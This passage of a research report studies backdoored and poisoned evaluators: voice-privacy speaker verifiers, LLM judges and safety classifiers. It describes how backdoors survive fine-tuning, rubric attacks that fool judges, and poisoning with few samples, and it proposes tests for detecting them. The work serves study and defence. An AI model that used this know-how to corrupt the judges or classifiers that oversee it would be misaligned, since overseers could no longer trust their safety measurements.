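The researchers could use the public anonymisers B4 and B5, public audiobook recordings, and the verifier from the 2024 challenge. Tomashenko and colleagues describe that verifier as a 512-channel ECAPA-TDNN adapted from a public training recipe, so a university lab could probably afford to train many copies. To keep the experiment harmless, they would not release the poisoned weights or enter them in a competition.

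They would train three versions from the same starting point:

| Verifier | Change to its training | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | The honest EER for each anonymiser |
| Backdoored | A planted rule to ignore the speaker in B5's output | Whether the rule raises B5's EER |
| Damaged | The same number of wrong labels, spread at random | How much of any rise comes from general damage |

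All three verifiers would then score the same recordings from B4 and B5, as well as untreated speech. If the backdoor works as intended, B5's EER will be much higher with the backdoored verifier than with the other two, while the results for B4 and untreated speech will barely change. If B4's EER also rises, the verifier may just be weak, which is why the experiment needs the damaged verifier as a control.

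An artificial trigger would test the geometry more precisely. The team could plant a rule based on a faint tone, then add the tone to the trial recordings, the enrolment recordings, both or neither. If the rule only adds a common part to the embeddings, the similarity scores should change while the EER stays about the same. When both sides contain the tone, the EER should rise only if the rule removes or scrambles speaker information.

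The team should also measure the backdoored verifier before and after the normal fine-tuning on B5's output. If fine-tuning removes the backdoor's effect, a poisoned checkpoint is much less of a threat to a properly run semi-informed test, but it could still distort a lazy-informed test, which skips fine-tuning.

The standard test includes only a few dozen people, so a change of one or two points could be chance. The researchers could choose their settings on the development set, which has 1,348 same-speaker and 27,362 different-speaker pairs, and repeat the training several times before using the test set. A rise of ten points on B5 alone, in every repetition, would be hard to explain without the backdoor.

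## Why pretrained evaluators fine-tuned on small datasets are exposed

A backdoor in a base checkpoint can bias a score only if it survives the fine-tuning that turns the checkpoint into an evaluator. That fine-tuning is often short, and the people doing it usually start from a checkpoint they couldn't afford to train themselves. The evaluator for the VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge is a useful example because its organisers have published how they built it.

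### The 2026 voice evaluator

The organisers train this evaluator in three stages, as outlined in the first section. Different people supply the speech for each stage, according to the evaluation plan by Miao and colleagues.

| Stage | Speech | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining WavLM-large, a general speech model | 94,000 hours from three large collections | Microsoft, which releases the finished model |
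| Training the base evaluator | About 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech | The Source Speaker Tracing Challenge supplies the speech, and the VoicePrivacy organisers train the model |
| Fine-tuning the final evaluator | The audiobook set train-clean-360, after anonymisation | The entrant |

Every entrant receives the same base checkpoint, which the organisers made by training WavLM-large together with an ECAPA-TDNN network on the converted speech. The multilingual part of the challenge also uses this checkpoint, and entrants fine-tune it separately for French, Spanish, English and German, so five evaluators in total are built from it.

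The converted speech comes from a competition to identify the original speaker behind a converted voice. Its organisers ran audiobook recordings of 1,172 people through eight voice converters, which produced more than 2.6 million utterances.

### Why the organisers added a stage

The 2024 evaluator was trained only on the output of the anonymiser under test, and Tomashenko and colleagues attribute some of its inflated equal error rates (EERs) to poor generalisation. The organisers needed a better re-identification attacker that entrants could still run with the compute they had.

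Because most anonymisers are voice converters, a verifier trained to recognise speakers in speech from many voice converters should need little further training on a new anonymiser. *DAST* (Arefeen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, and the evaluation plan cites it for the training details.

DAST is a verifier trained in three stages. Stage I used more than a million ordinary recordings of 5,944 people, with WavLM frozen so that only the layers on top of it changed. Stage II used the converted speech, and Stage III used the output of one anonymiser. The official evaluator skips Stage I. In the researchers' tests, adding Stage I before Stage II lowered the EER by only 0.2 to 2.8 points.

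The table shows DAST's EERs on the seven anonymisers from the Attacker Challenge. The last column is for the same network without the first two stages.

| Anonymiser | No speech from this anonymiser | 10% of its training speech | All of its training speech | Its training speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 21.4% | 17.9% | 15.7% | 19.7% |
| B4 | 18.1% | 13.9% | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| B5 | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% | 22.8% |
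| T8-5 | 30.5% | 26.6% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| T10-2 | 8.3% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 24.7% |
| T12-5 | 27.8% | 20.7% | 18.9% | 25.2% |
| T25-1 | 29.9% | 23.9% | 20.8% | 26.4% |

Ten percent of the training speech is about 10,400 utterances, or 11 per speaker. With that much data, DAST beat the network trained on the full set alone against every anonymiser. Arefeen and colleagues write that it also beat all earlier attackers on all seven anonymisers, but their results show one narrow exception on T8-5, where the top challenge team had reached 26.4%.

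The design saves a lot of work. The researchers ran their experiments on a single GPU and released the Stage II checkpoint so that others could skip the compute-heavy part. The design also produces a much stronger attacker. On the old same-gender pairs, the full version scores 13.8% on the anonymiser B4, so a better verifier alone could explain B4's fall to 14.3% in the 2026 test.

The T10-2 results show how much the checkpoint matters. A verifier trained only on the speech T10-2's developers supplied had an EER of 24.7%, while one that had not been trained on any T10-2 speech had an EER of 8.3%. Arefeen and colleagues suggest that some voice converters in Stage II resemble T10-2. The supplied speech also broke the rule on randomisation, which may have made it poor training material. Either way, a strong checkpoint gives the entrant's data less influence over the score but also makes every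 entrant's score depend on the people who trained the checkpoint.

### Tampering upstream

A saboteur who alters a checkpoint affects everyone who later builds on it. Several research teams have already used the 2026 evaluator outside the competition. Kim and colleagues used it to test an anonymiser for live speech, Panariello and colleagues used it in their work on adversarial noise, and *Listen to the Features* (2026) used the organisers' tools to test another new anonymiser. A fault in the organisers' checkpoint would have affected all three. *VoxAnon* (2026) tests each anonymiser with four attackers, only one of which is the 2026 evaluator, so it is less exposed. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with the checkpoint.

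The earlier a saboteur acts, the more training the backdoor has to survive. A backdoor planted in WavLM would have to survive the organisers' training on 9,000 hours of converted speech and then the entrant's fine-tuning, while one planted in the organisers' finished checkpoint would only have to survive the fine-tuning. The saboteur could also poison the converted speech, which would plant the backdoor during the organisers' training.

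LLM judges and safety classifiers have the same weak point, which is the pretrained checkpoint they start from. Tong and colleagues built their main judge from Mistral-7B, which anyone can download, and many teams start from similar public models. A team may check its fine-tuning data carefully and still inherit whatever is in the checkpoint.

### Tampering downstream

In the voice challenge, the party being tested produces all the speech used to adapt the evaluator. The main safeguards, described in the first section, are fixed scripts and settings and the submission of all anonymised speech for checking. Miao and colleagues also require entrants to process the training, development and test speech with the same anonymiser. The anonymiser must choose pseudo-speakers by the same procedure for every utterance, without using speaker labels.

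Unsuitable training speech could get past these rules. The required files include the recordings, the results and a written description of the system, but not the anonymiser itself, so the organisers can't rerun it to confirm that the same software produced both the training and the test speech. A mismatch can matter a great deal, as in the earlier experiment where replacing one component of B5 raised its EER by nine points.

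Nobody appears to have tested the effect of deliberately spoiling fine-tuning speech. The closest evidence comes from Panariello and colleagues, who added noise to enrolment recordings. The noise disrupts the anonymiser rather than the evaluator, so it also worked with the older 2024 evaluator, raising B4's EER from 30% to 48%. An entrant might be able to spoil training speech the same way without knowing the evaluator's weights, although anyone who played a few of the garbled recordings would notice.

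A strong checkpoint offers some protection. If fine-tuning on an entrant's speech pushed the EER well above the checkpoint's, the organisers would have good reason to distrust that speech. DAST, for example, had an EER of 18% on B4 before training on any of B4's output. The 2026 rules collect an extra score from a lazy-informed attacker, but Kim and colleagues describe its verifier as trained on original speech. Such a verifier is too weak for this comparison. After Stage I alone, DAST's EER was above 43% on six of the seven anonymisers.

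### Why fine-tuning may leave a hidden rule in place

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the examples it receives. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. The backdoor may still fade, because training can change weights that it shares with the model's other behavior.

The weights may also move very little. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, give an upper limit on how far they can move in T steps of ordinary gradient descent:

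distance ≤ (γ / L) × [(1 + ηL)^T − 1]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and γ is the size of the gradient at the start, or how strongly the new data pushes on the weights. L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. When η × L × T is small, the limit is roughly η × γ × T. A checkpoint that already does the new task well has a small γ, so fine-tuning tends to change it little. The 2026 design is meant to produce this kind of checkpoint.

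The formula doesn't show how far fine-tuning moved the voice evaluator's weights, and DAST doesn't report it. In Stage III, the researchers replaced the layer that names the training speakers. A new layer makes many errors at first, which produces large gradients for the other weights. They also used an optimiser that rescales each step, and the same initial learning rate as in the earlier stages. Their settings imply about 6,500 updates with the full training set and 1,950 with 10% of it, compared with about 20,500 in Stage II. Stage III uses few hours of speech, but 6,500 updates could change the model considerably.

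Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the type of trigger. A trigger that the anonymiser leaves in all its output would also be in the correctly labelled training speech, here 104,014 utterances, so fine-tuning would work directly against the backdoor's rule.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such contradictions in language models, using the length of the input text as the trigger. When 100 correctly labelled texts of the trigger length were added to the poisoned training data, a backdoor tied to one exact length worked 78% of the time, down from 97% with 20 such texts. A backdoor tied to any length above a threshold still worked 95% of the time. The voice evaluator would receive about a thousand times as many contradictory examples, so a backdoor of this kind would probably weaken a lot.

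A trigger that appears only in the test recordings would avoid this problem, but the entrant produces those recordings, so the saboteur would need the entrant's help or would have to enter the competition. Adding a sound to the test speech alone would also break the rule that all speech must go through the same anonymiser, and the organisers could compare the two sets of files.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

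An ordinary backdoor often doesn't survive further fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three small language models that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger made the model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, as a cautious user might, and afterwards on mathematics and programming problems.

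They compared an ordinary backdoor triggered by rare words with their own method, P-Trojan. P-Trojan searches for trigger words that make learning the backdoor and learning the normal task push the model in similar directions, so clean training reinforces the backdoor instead of erasing it. The table shows how often each backdoor worked.

| Model | Ordinary: at release | Ordinary: after clean reviews | P-Trojan: at release | P-Trojan: after clean reviews | P-Trojan: after all fine-tuning |
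|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This persistence came partly from the user's own efforts to keep the model good at its original task. The final column shows results for training that mixed some film reviews in with the new problems. When Cui and colleagues left the reviews out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 81%. People who fine-tune an evaluator want to preserve its skill at judging or at recognising speakers, so they may also preserve a backdoor tied to that skill.

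A backdoor can also partly survive training on an unrelated task. Wen and colleagues taught a language model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, whenever the input was long enough. They planted the backdoor using programming questions and then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic. The backdoor's success rate fell from close to 100% on sufficiently long inputs to about 40%. The model sorted news with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for one fine-tuned from a clean checkpoint, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

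The best evidence that a backdoor's location in a model matters comes from robotics. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take camera images and written instructions and output a robot's movements. When the researchers fine-tuned clean models on several tasks, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions. They then planted a backdoor in selected parts of one such model, OpenVLA-7B, and fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations of new tasks.

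| Where they planted the backdoor | Success rate after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Only the parts that barely change | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
| Only the parts that change a lot | 10.8% |

These are averages over four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug. With the backdoor in the stable parts, the robot completed 92% to 98% of tasks without the trigger but at most 5.4% with it. On a real robot arm, the average attack success rate was 79.8%, but this result is harder to interpret because even the clean model completed only 29% of the tasks.

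### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

Testing a checkpoint before fine-tuning may not reveal a backdoor. Jin and colleagues designed one that stays dormant in the released model and becomes active when the user fine-tunes the model on clean data.

They worked with image encoders, which turn pictures into features for other tasks, much as WavLM does with sound. They made several fine-tuned copies of an encoder to simulate how a future user might adapt it, and used the copies to design a faint visual pattern as the trigger. They then trained the encoder on both the expected task and the backdoor. Before release, they trained it once more to suppress its response to the trigger.

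In one test, the task was to sort aerial photographs into 45 categories, and the trigger was meant to make every picture count as a parking lot. The trigger worked on 0.01% of pictures before the user's fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. But the released encoder also classified only 2% of clean pictures correctly, which is about chance. Because it couldn't yet do the task, testing it on that task at release would have shown little about any backdoor.

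Earlier attacks of this kind failed when the user fine-tuned every layer instead of keeping some frozen, and one fell from a 99% success rate to zero. Jin and colleagues think their attack survives because the encoder learns the backdoor and the real task together. Consistent with this, encoders that had learned the real task better before release had higher attack success rates after fine-tuning, although the researchers say they haven't established how the backdoor becomes active again.

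The saboteur has to predict the user's task fairly well. The attack still worked when the user had a different collection of aerial photographs. The trigger changed 87% of eligible pictures to the target category with one type of encoder and 49% with another. The attack failed when the researchers prepared the encoder for photographs of house numbers and then fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. Although the categories were the same, the trigger's success rate fell from 45% to 0.04%. A detector designed for the CLIP family of encoders flagged all five backdoored CLIP models.

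### How far these results apply to evaluators

None of these experiments tested a speaker verifier or a model that evaluates another system. The results apply most directly to safety classifiers and LLM judges. Safety classifiers sort text into categories, as the models in Cui and colleagues' study did, and developers often fine-tune them from open language models. The largest model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters, so the near-perfect persistence might not hold for the larger models that many teams use as judges. A later section covers clean fine-tuning as a repair for the backdoored judges in BadJudge.

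The image encoders are the closest match for the voice evaluator, since in both cases the user adds a new classification layer to a pretrained encoder and fine-tunes it. The saboteur's hardest task would be much easier in the voice challenge, because the VoicePrivacy organisers publish the fine-tuning corpus and script, whereas Jin and colleagues' attacker has to guess what the user will do. The base checkpoint was probably also trained on the same speakers. Its converted speech came from 1,172 LibriSpeech readers, the combined number of speakers in LibriSpeech's two clean training sets, and entrants anonymise one of those sets.

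However, the image backdoor forces pictures into a chosen category, and a verifier's classification layer is removed before the test. A saboteur would instead need a backdoor that removes speaker information from the embeddings and persists through fine-tuning on correctly labelled examples that contain its trigger. A backdoor could plausibly survive in a voice evaluator, but the evidence is much weaker than for language models.

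### Small datasets and the number of poisoned examples

Research on language models suggests it is only partly true that a small fine-tuning set is easier to poison than a large one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

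The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data.

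If a saboteur needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, those examples are easier to hide in a large dataset. The table uses 250 examples as an illustration.

| Training set | Number of examples | Share if 250 are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Converted speech for the base voice evaluator | 2.6 million | 0.01% |
| Anonymised speech for the final voice evaluator | 104,014 | 0.24% |
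| The 10% sample in the DAST experiment | About 10,400 | 2.4% |
| A small set of human labels for an LLM judge | 1,000 | 25% |

A team with 1,000 labelled examples could read all of them, and would probably notice if a quarter were wrong, but nobody is likely to listen to 2.6 million utterances. A saboteur who doesn't control the whole dataset is therefore less likely to be caught altering the pretraining data than the fine-tuning data. The voice entrant is an exception because the entrant's anonymiser produces the whole fine-tuning set, and so can alter as large a share of it as needed.

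The 250 figure won't apply to every backdoor. Wen and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned examples to make their length trigger work 91% of the time. The early attacks on speaker verifiers poisoned 15% of the training data. Fortier and colleagues found that one of those methods failed on a larger dataset, so the number of poisoned examples needed may not stay constant as speech datasets grow.

Small datasets may also provide too little training to remove a backdoor already in the checkpoint. The study that trained the 72 models planted a backdoor in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, which made it switch from English to German. During at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training.

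This is a reason to fine-tune the voice evaluator on the full training set, even when 10% of it gives nearly the same EER. The full set would give the evaluator more than three times as many updates and about ten times as many different recordings that might contradict a hidden rule. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough to remove such a rule.

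## Testing an evaluator by its behaviour

A tester who can't inspect an evaluator's weights can still run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with a trusted reference. These checks catch many accidental faults, but deliberate ones are harder to find because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears.

### Agreement with trusted labels

The usual check on an LLM judge or safety classifier is to have people label some replies and count how often the evaluator agrees. Suppose a share q of the available replies contains a trigger. If the tester picks n of them at random, the chance that none contains the trigger is

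(1 − q)^n

With q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of missing the trigger is about 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 labelled replies. If the trigger never occurs in the material, q is zero and the chance of missing it is 100%, however many replies people label.

A tester can also sample replies that contain the trigger without noticing its effect. About three of those 3,000 replies would contain it, and any errors it caused would be hard to spot among the 180 or so ordinary mistakes that a judge with 94% accuracy would make on the rest.

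Sampling from the replies the judge is scoring, separately for each system, helps a lot because a trigger can only change a score through the replies that contain it. To lower a system's measured unsafe rate by five percentage points, the trigger must change the labels of at least 5% of that system's replies, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of these only 0.6% of the time. In the earlier example, about 20 of 100 replies from defence A are unsafe, and an honest judge misses two of them. If the trigger caused five more misses, the total would be seven, which an honest judge would reach only about once in 400 samples.

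A tester who relies on labels for other systems' replies loses this advantage. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges with high validation scores could fail when the attack or the chatbot changed, partly because some attacks produce garbled replies. The effect of an attack also depended on the chatbot, so measuring a judge's accuracy once per attack isn't enough.

In voice privacy, this check can't tell a good anonymiser from a bad verifier, because the privacy score measures the verifier's disagreement with the true labels.

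### A judge that passes its benchmark and fails elsewhere

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) report the original experiment on an attack mentioned earlier, which rewrites only a judge's scoring instructions, or rubric. They assumed that the saboteur can edit the rubric and has a few labelled examples from both the benchmark people use to approve the judge and the target data the judge will score later.

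The researchers had a language model rewrite a judge's rubric over several rounds. They gave it the judge's real mistakes on the benchmark, but on the target data they gave it correct verdicts labelled as mistakes, so its attempted corrections made the judge worse there. They kept only rubrics that matched or beat the original on held-out benchmark examples, then chose the one that did worst on the target data.

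The table shows how often the judge, Qwen3-14B, picked the same answer as people did from a pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Benchmark: original rubric | Benchmark: rewritten | Target: original rubric | Target: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | 72.8% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Creative) | 72.8% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 54.7% |
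| Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) | 67.4% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 62.7% |

In the worst case, a rubric lowered accuracy on the target data by 27.9 points while raising accuracy on the benchmark by two, so a team choosing rubrics by benchmark score would have preferred it. The same rubric also lowered the target accuracy of two other judges, by 21.7 points for Gemma-3-27B and 18.8 for DeepSeek-V3.

Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the worst case, because tuning a rubric on that benchmark alone raised target accuracy to 85.0%. In the other harmlessness test, the same kind of tuning lowered target accuracy by 4.7 points and the attack lowered it by 7.1, so a careful team could cause part of that damage by accident.

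Reading the rubric is a poor safeguard, since human reviewers preferred the rewritten versions in blind comparisons. Ding and colleagues tried three other defences. In the worst case, the loss was 27.9 points without a defence, 25.3 when the judge was shown correctly labelled examples, and 25.7 with a majority vote of three judges. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark did not reduce the loss in that case, but it removed between a third and just over half of the loss in the other three tests.

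The benchmark also did not detect a change in the judge's behaviour on similar material. The researchers trained chatbots on the judge's preferences, using only data from the benchmark's domain. Chatbots trained with the rewritten rubric won only 34% to 43% of head-to-head comparisons on that domain against those trained with the original.

A tester who has kept a trusted earlier rubric could score the same replies with both versions and count the verdicts that change. Accuracy can't fall by 27.9 points unless at least 27.9% of verdicts change, so this comparison would expose the worst case without new labels. People would still have to read some of the replies to decide which rubric was right. Ding and colleagues didn't test this method.

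### The gap between familiar and new speakers

For voice anonymisers, Panariello and colleagues designed a check for signs of a badly trained verifier. They set aside 10% of the verifier's training speech as validation data. They used five of each person's recordings for enrolment and the rest as trials, which gave about eight comparisons per person. They then compared the EER on this data with the EER on the normal test.

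The validation EER is always lower than the test EER because the verifier has trained on other recordings of the people in the validation data. A verifier trained and tested on speech from the anonymiser B3 had an EER of 27% on the test data and 11% on the validation data. When a verifier trained on B3's speech was tested on B4's, as in the mismatch experiments described earlier, the figures were 44% and 10%.

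In both cases, the validation data was B3 speech, so the validation EER barely changed. This EER measures how well the verifier recognises people in its own training speech. A verifier that does well on validation but scores near chance on the test has probably learned something that doesn't carry over to the test speech.

To decide how large a gap is normal, the researchers plotted each evaluation's validation EER against its test EER and fitted a straight line through the evaluations they considered sound. A point below the line has a lower validation EER than expected for its test EER, which suggests a mismatch. The anonymiser C1 and the version of B3 with fixed target voices were farthest below the line, and both moved closer to it when the researchers trained the verifier properly.

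The line appears to be fitted to only five baseline anonymisers, two of which are variants of the same system. A fitted line runs through the middle of its points, so some sound evaluations will also fall below it. According to the paper's abstract, the method identified every overestimate, but according to the text, "nearly all" the mismatched points fell below the line. The method is useful for choosing which evaluations to investigate, but it can't prove that one is wrong.

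The five reference evaluations were not especially strong either, since later attacks cut the EERs of B3, B4 and B5 by about 7 to 11 points. Testers can therefore use the line to detect a verifier that is worse than the standard 2024 recipe, but not a weakness in the recipe itself. They would have to fit a new line for the 2026 evaluator, which starts from a different checkpoint.

A backdoor could pass this check if the anonymiser leaves the trigger in all its output. The validation recordings would then contain the trigger too, and both EERs would rise. For example, if the trigger forces 30% of same-speaker pairs to the lowest score in both sets, the bell-curve model used earlier predicts that the matched B3 verifier's test EER would rise from 27% to 41% and its validation EER from 11% to 32%. The gap would shrink from 16 points to 9, so the evaluation with the backdoor would look better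 matched than the one without it.

A strong anonymiser could also produce a validation EER of 32%, though the figure might seem suspicious because the verifier has trained on these people. If the trigger were only in the test recordings, the validation EER would stay at 11%, and the 30-point gap would be easy to see.

### Controls with a known answer

A tester can also give the evaluator inputs whose correct results are already known. A competent verifier should recognise speakers in untreated speech and in speech altered by a weak anonymiser. A competent judge should flag plainly unsafe replies and pass plainly safe ones.

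The 2026 challenge results by Miao and colleagues include a control of this kind, the simple McAdams anonymiser B2 described earlier. Its EER on the English test was 4.7%, compared with 3.9% for untreated speech, so the evaluator could still recognise speakers when protection was weak.

The multilingual results are stranger. In every language, speech anonymised with BM1, one of the baseline anonymisers, had a lower EER than the original speech, as if anonymisation had made people easier to recognise. BM1 keeps the content and pitch of the speech and replaces the voice with one based on a pool of other speakers.

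| Language | Development set: original | Development set: BM1 | Evaluation set: original | Evaluation set: BM1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6.2% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Spanish | 9.0% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| English | 2.2% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| German | 3.0% | 1.5% | 11.4% | 1.6% |

German speech in the evaluation set has the largest difference, 11.4% against 1.6%. Wrong speaker labels can't be the main cause, because the results from BM1's verifier almost always matched the labels for the same recordings.

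A mismatched verifier is a more likely cause. The organisers fine-tuned BM1's verifier on BM1's German output, but they don't state how they tuned the verifier for original speech. If they used the base evaluator unchanged, it would be poorly suited to natural German because it was trained on voice-converted English. This would also explain why English has the smallest difference in both sets.

A mismatch alone doesn't explain why the EER for original German speech is almost four times as high on the evaluation set as on the development set. Each set has only 30 speakers, so a few people who changed microphones or rooms between recordings could make a large difference. BM1 regenerates all the speech with the same software, which might remove these differences. It might also give each person a similar new voice every time, as C1 did, and so add a clue to their identity.

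To find out, the organisers could fine-tune a verifier on original German speech and repeat the test. An EER of about 2% would suggest that the mismatch was the cause. If it stayed near 11%, they could check whether a few speakers caused most of the errors. These figures give no evidence of sabotage.

This odd result casts doubt mainly on the verifier used for the original speech, and little on BM1's score. An EER of 1.6% means that BM1's verifier recognised nearly everyone, so BM1 offers almost no protection. A control only tests the verifier that processes it, and in a semi-informed test each anonymiser has its own verifier.

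A deliberately weakened version of the anonymiser under test would therefore be better. BM2 and BM3 are close to being a weakened and a full version of the same system. Both transcribe speech and read it out in an artificial voice, but BM2 also copies a version of the original pitch, loudness and timing. Its German EER is 12.1%, while BM3's is 47.3%. The German verifier for BM2 could therefore clearly find speaker information in that kind of synthetic speech when it was present.

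A weakened version of the anonymiser would also keep any trigger that its speech generator leaves in the output. If the verifier has a backdoor that hides speakers, it will perform badly even on the weakened version, where an uncompromised verifier should succeed. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have tried the test. The organisers would need to run the anonymiser themselves, because a dishonest entrant could leave the trigger out of the weakened version.

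BM3's EER is 22.7% in English but 46% to 47% in the other three languages. The base evaluator was trained on English audiobook readers, so it may be worse at finding BM3's remaining cues in other languages. The wording of the English books might also reveal more about the speaker's identity. The cause matters because BM3's average of 40.5% is just above the 40% threshold for the top privacy category.

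A similar control would work for LLM judges. The tester could insert known unsafe passages into a system's real replies and leave the rest unchanged, so that any trigger stays in place. Given 50 such replies, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 should flag about 45. The backdoored safety classifier in BadJudge had a sensitivity of about 0.17 on text with the trigger, so it would flag eight or nine. But the control will miss a trigger tied to a particular kind of request unless the tester happens to include that kind.

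### Comparing independent evaluators

Tomashenko and colleagues report that the 55 submissions to the VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge included verifiers built from several pretrained models. The most successful team used a ResNet34, a type of network first designed for images. Others used wav2vec 2.0 from Meta or TitaNet from NVIDIA.

Testers can run several verifiers and take the lowest EER, so one strong, clean verifier is enough to correct the result of a sabotaged one. To bias the result, a saboteur would have to weaken every strong verifier in the comparison. Testers can't correct LLM judges this way, so they have to collect the replies on which the judges disagree and ask people to label them. People should also label some replies on which the judges agree, in case all the judges make the same mistake.

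Uncompromised evaluators disagree a lot, which makes a compromised one harder to spot. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* tested 4,949 speakers with three verifiers and listed the easiest and hardest speakers to identify for each verifier. When only the verifier changed, an average of 39% of the speakers on either "easiest" list were on both. For the "hardest" lists, the average was 47%. All three verifiers were trained on the same audiobook corpus, so differences in design and starting weights were enough to cause this much disagreement.

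A verifier is more suspicious if it does much worse than the others on one anonymiser and about as well on the rest. The closest example is the official 2024 verifier on T10-2, where the EER was 40.4%, compared with 8.3% using DAST. The known problems with T10-2's training speech may be enough to explain this gap, although it also looks like what a saboteur would want.

Comparing evaluators is less useful when they are built from the same base checkpoint. If each of three judges independently has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, all three are compromised about once in 8,000 cases. If the only risk comes from a checkpoint they share, the chance that all three are compromised is 5%, and adding more judges built from that checkpoint doesn't reduce it. The five evaluators in the 2026 voice challenge have this weakness.

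Evaluators can also share training examples, labels or instructions. The majority vote in the rubric experiment helped by at most 3.7 points, and Ding and colleagues conclude that the judges' errors can remain correlated. A different name or developer is therefore weak evidence of independence, so a tester choosing a second evaluator should find out where its checkpoint, data and instructions came from.

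### Similarity rank disclosure

Scoring the same test in other ways can reveal problems that the EER misses. *Beyond EER* (2026) tested anonymisers on several measures, using more than 22,000 speech segments per system. No anonymiser was best on every measure, so relying on only one can be misleading.

Similarity rank disclosure measures how much a recording reveals about who is speaking. For each anonymised recording, the tester ranks a set of known speakers from most to least similar to the recording, then notes the actual speaker's position. If the anonymiser is perfect, the actual speaker is equally likely to be at any position.

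Let N be the number of known speakers and p the share of recordings for which the right person has a given rank. The disclosure at that rank, in bits, is

log₂(N × p)

With 40 speakers, random guessing ranks the right person first 2.5% of the time, which corresponds to a disclosure of 0 bits. If the right person is always ranked first, the disclosure is log₂(40), or 5.3 bits. Chandra and colleagues applied this measure to anonymisers from the 2024 challenge, using verifiers trained on each anonymiser's output. The EERs they obtained differ slightly from the official ones.

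| Anonymiser | EER | Right person ranked first | Highest disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 12.8% | 2.35 bits |
| B5 | 34.3% | 7.6% | 1.60 bits |
| T25-1 | 39.8% | 4.9% | 0.96 bits |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.4% | 4.79 bits |
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.6% | 0.88 bits |

T10-2 and T8-5 have almost the same EER, but T10-2 reveals the speaker about 15 times as often. Even a verifier trained only on ordinary speech ranked the right person first for 21% of T10-2's recordings, compared with at most 6% for the other anonymisers.

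Chandra and colleagues suspect that the software regenerated T10-2's enrolment recordings in the original voices instead of anonymising them. The standard test would then compare original voices with disguised ones, which raises the EER. Their own test avoided this mismatch because it pooled all the recordings and divided them again.

That probably isn't the whole explanation, because enrolment recordings make up less than a quarter of the pool, too few to produce a 69% success rate by themselves. Each person's disguised recordings must also resemble one another. The paper attributes this to T10-2, which seems to have given each person a single new voice. Whatever the exact cause, this measure and DAST both suggest that T10-2's high EER came from a flawed test.

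Similarity rank disclosure doesn't use a decision threshold, but it still needs a model to turn speech into embeddings. A verifier trained on ordinary speech ranked the correct speaker first for only 3.6% of B3's recordings, compared with 12.8% after retraining. Chandra and colleagues warn that a weak model can make this measure overestimate privacy too. A backdoor that removed speaker information would make the ranks look random, as a perfect anonymiser would.

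Cruder sabotage might be detectable in the rankings. If a trigger pushed only same-speaker pairs to the bottom of the ranking, the correct speaker would come last far more often than by chance. Neither a weak verifier nor a good anonymiser should cause that, so testers should check the full distribution of ranks as well as the average.

Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues, in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, point out that researchers can apply new measures to old tests without the recordings or the verifier if the testers publish the similarity scores. Publishing the scores makes it easier to find problems such as T10-2's, but it can't recover speaker information that the original verifier failed to detect.

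One feature that Chandra and colleagues tried, pitch, doesn't depend on a trained model. They measured each speaker's pitch with a fixed algorithm called pYIN and compared the distributions. This method has no training data to poison, so nobody can plant a backdoor in it that way. The test is weak, since pitch rarely identified the speaker after anonymisation. But if it found a clear leak in a system that a trained verifier had rated as private, the tester would have good reason to distrust the verifier.

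## Inspecting, repairing and tracing an evaluator

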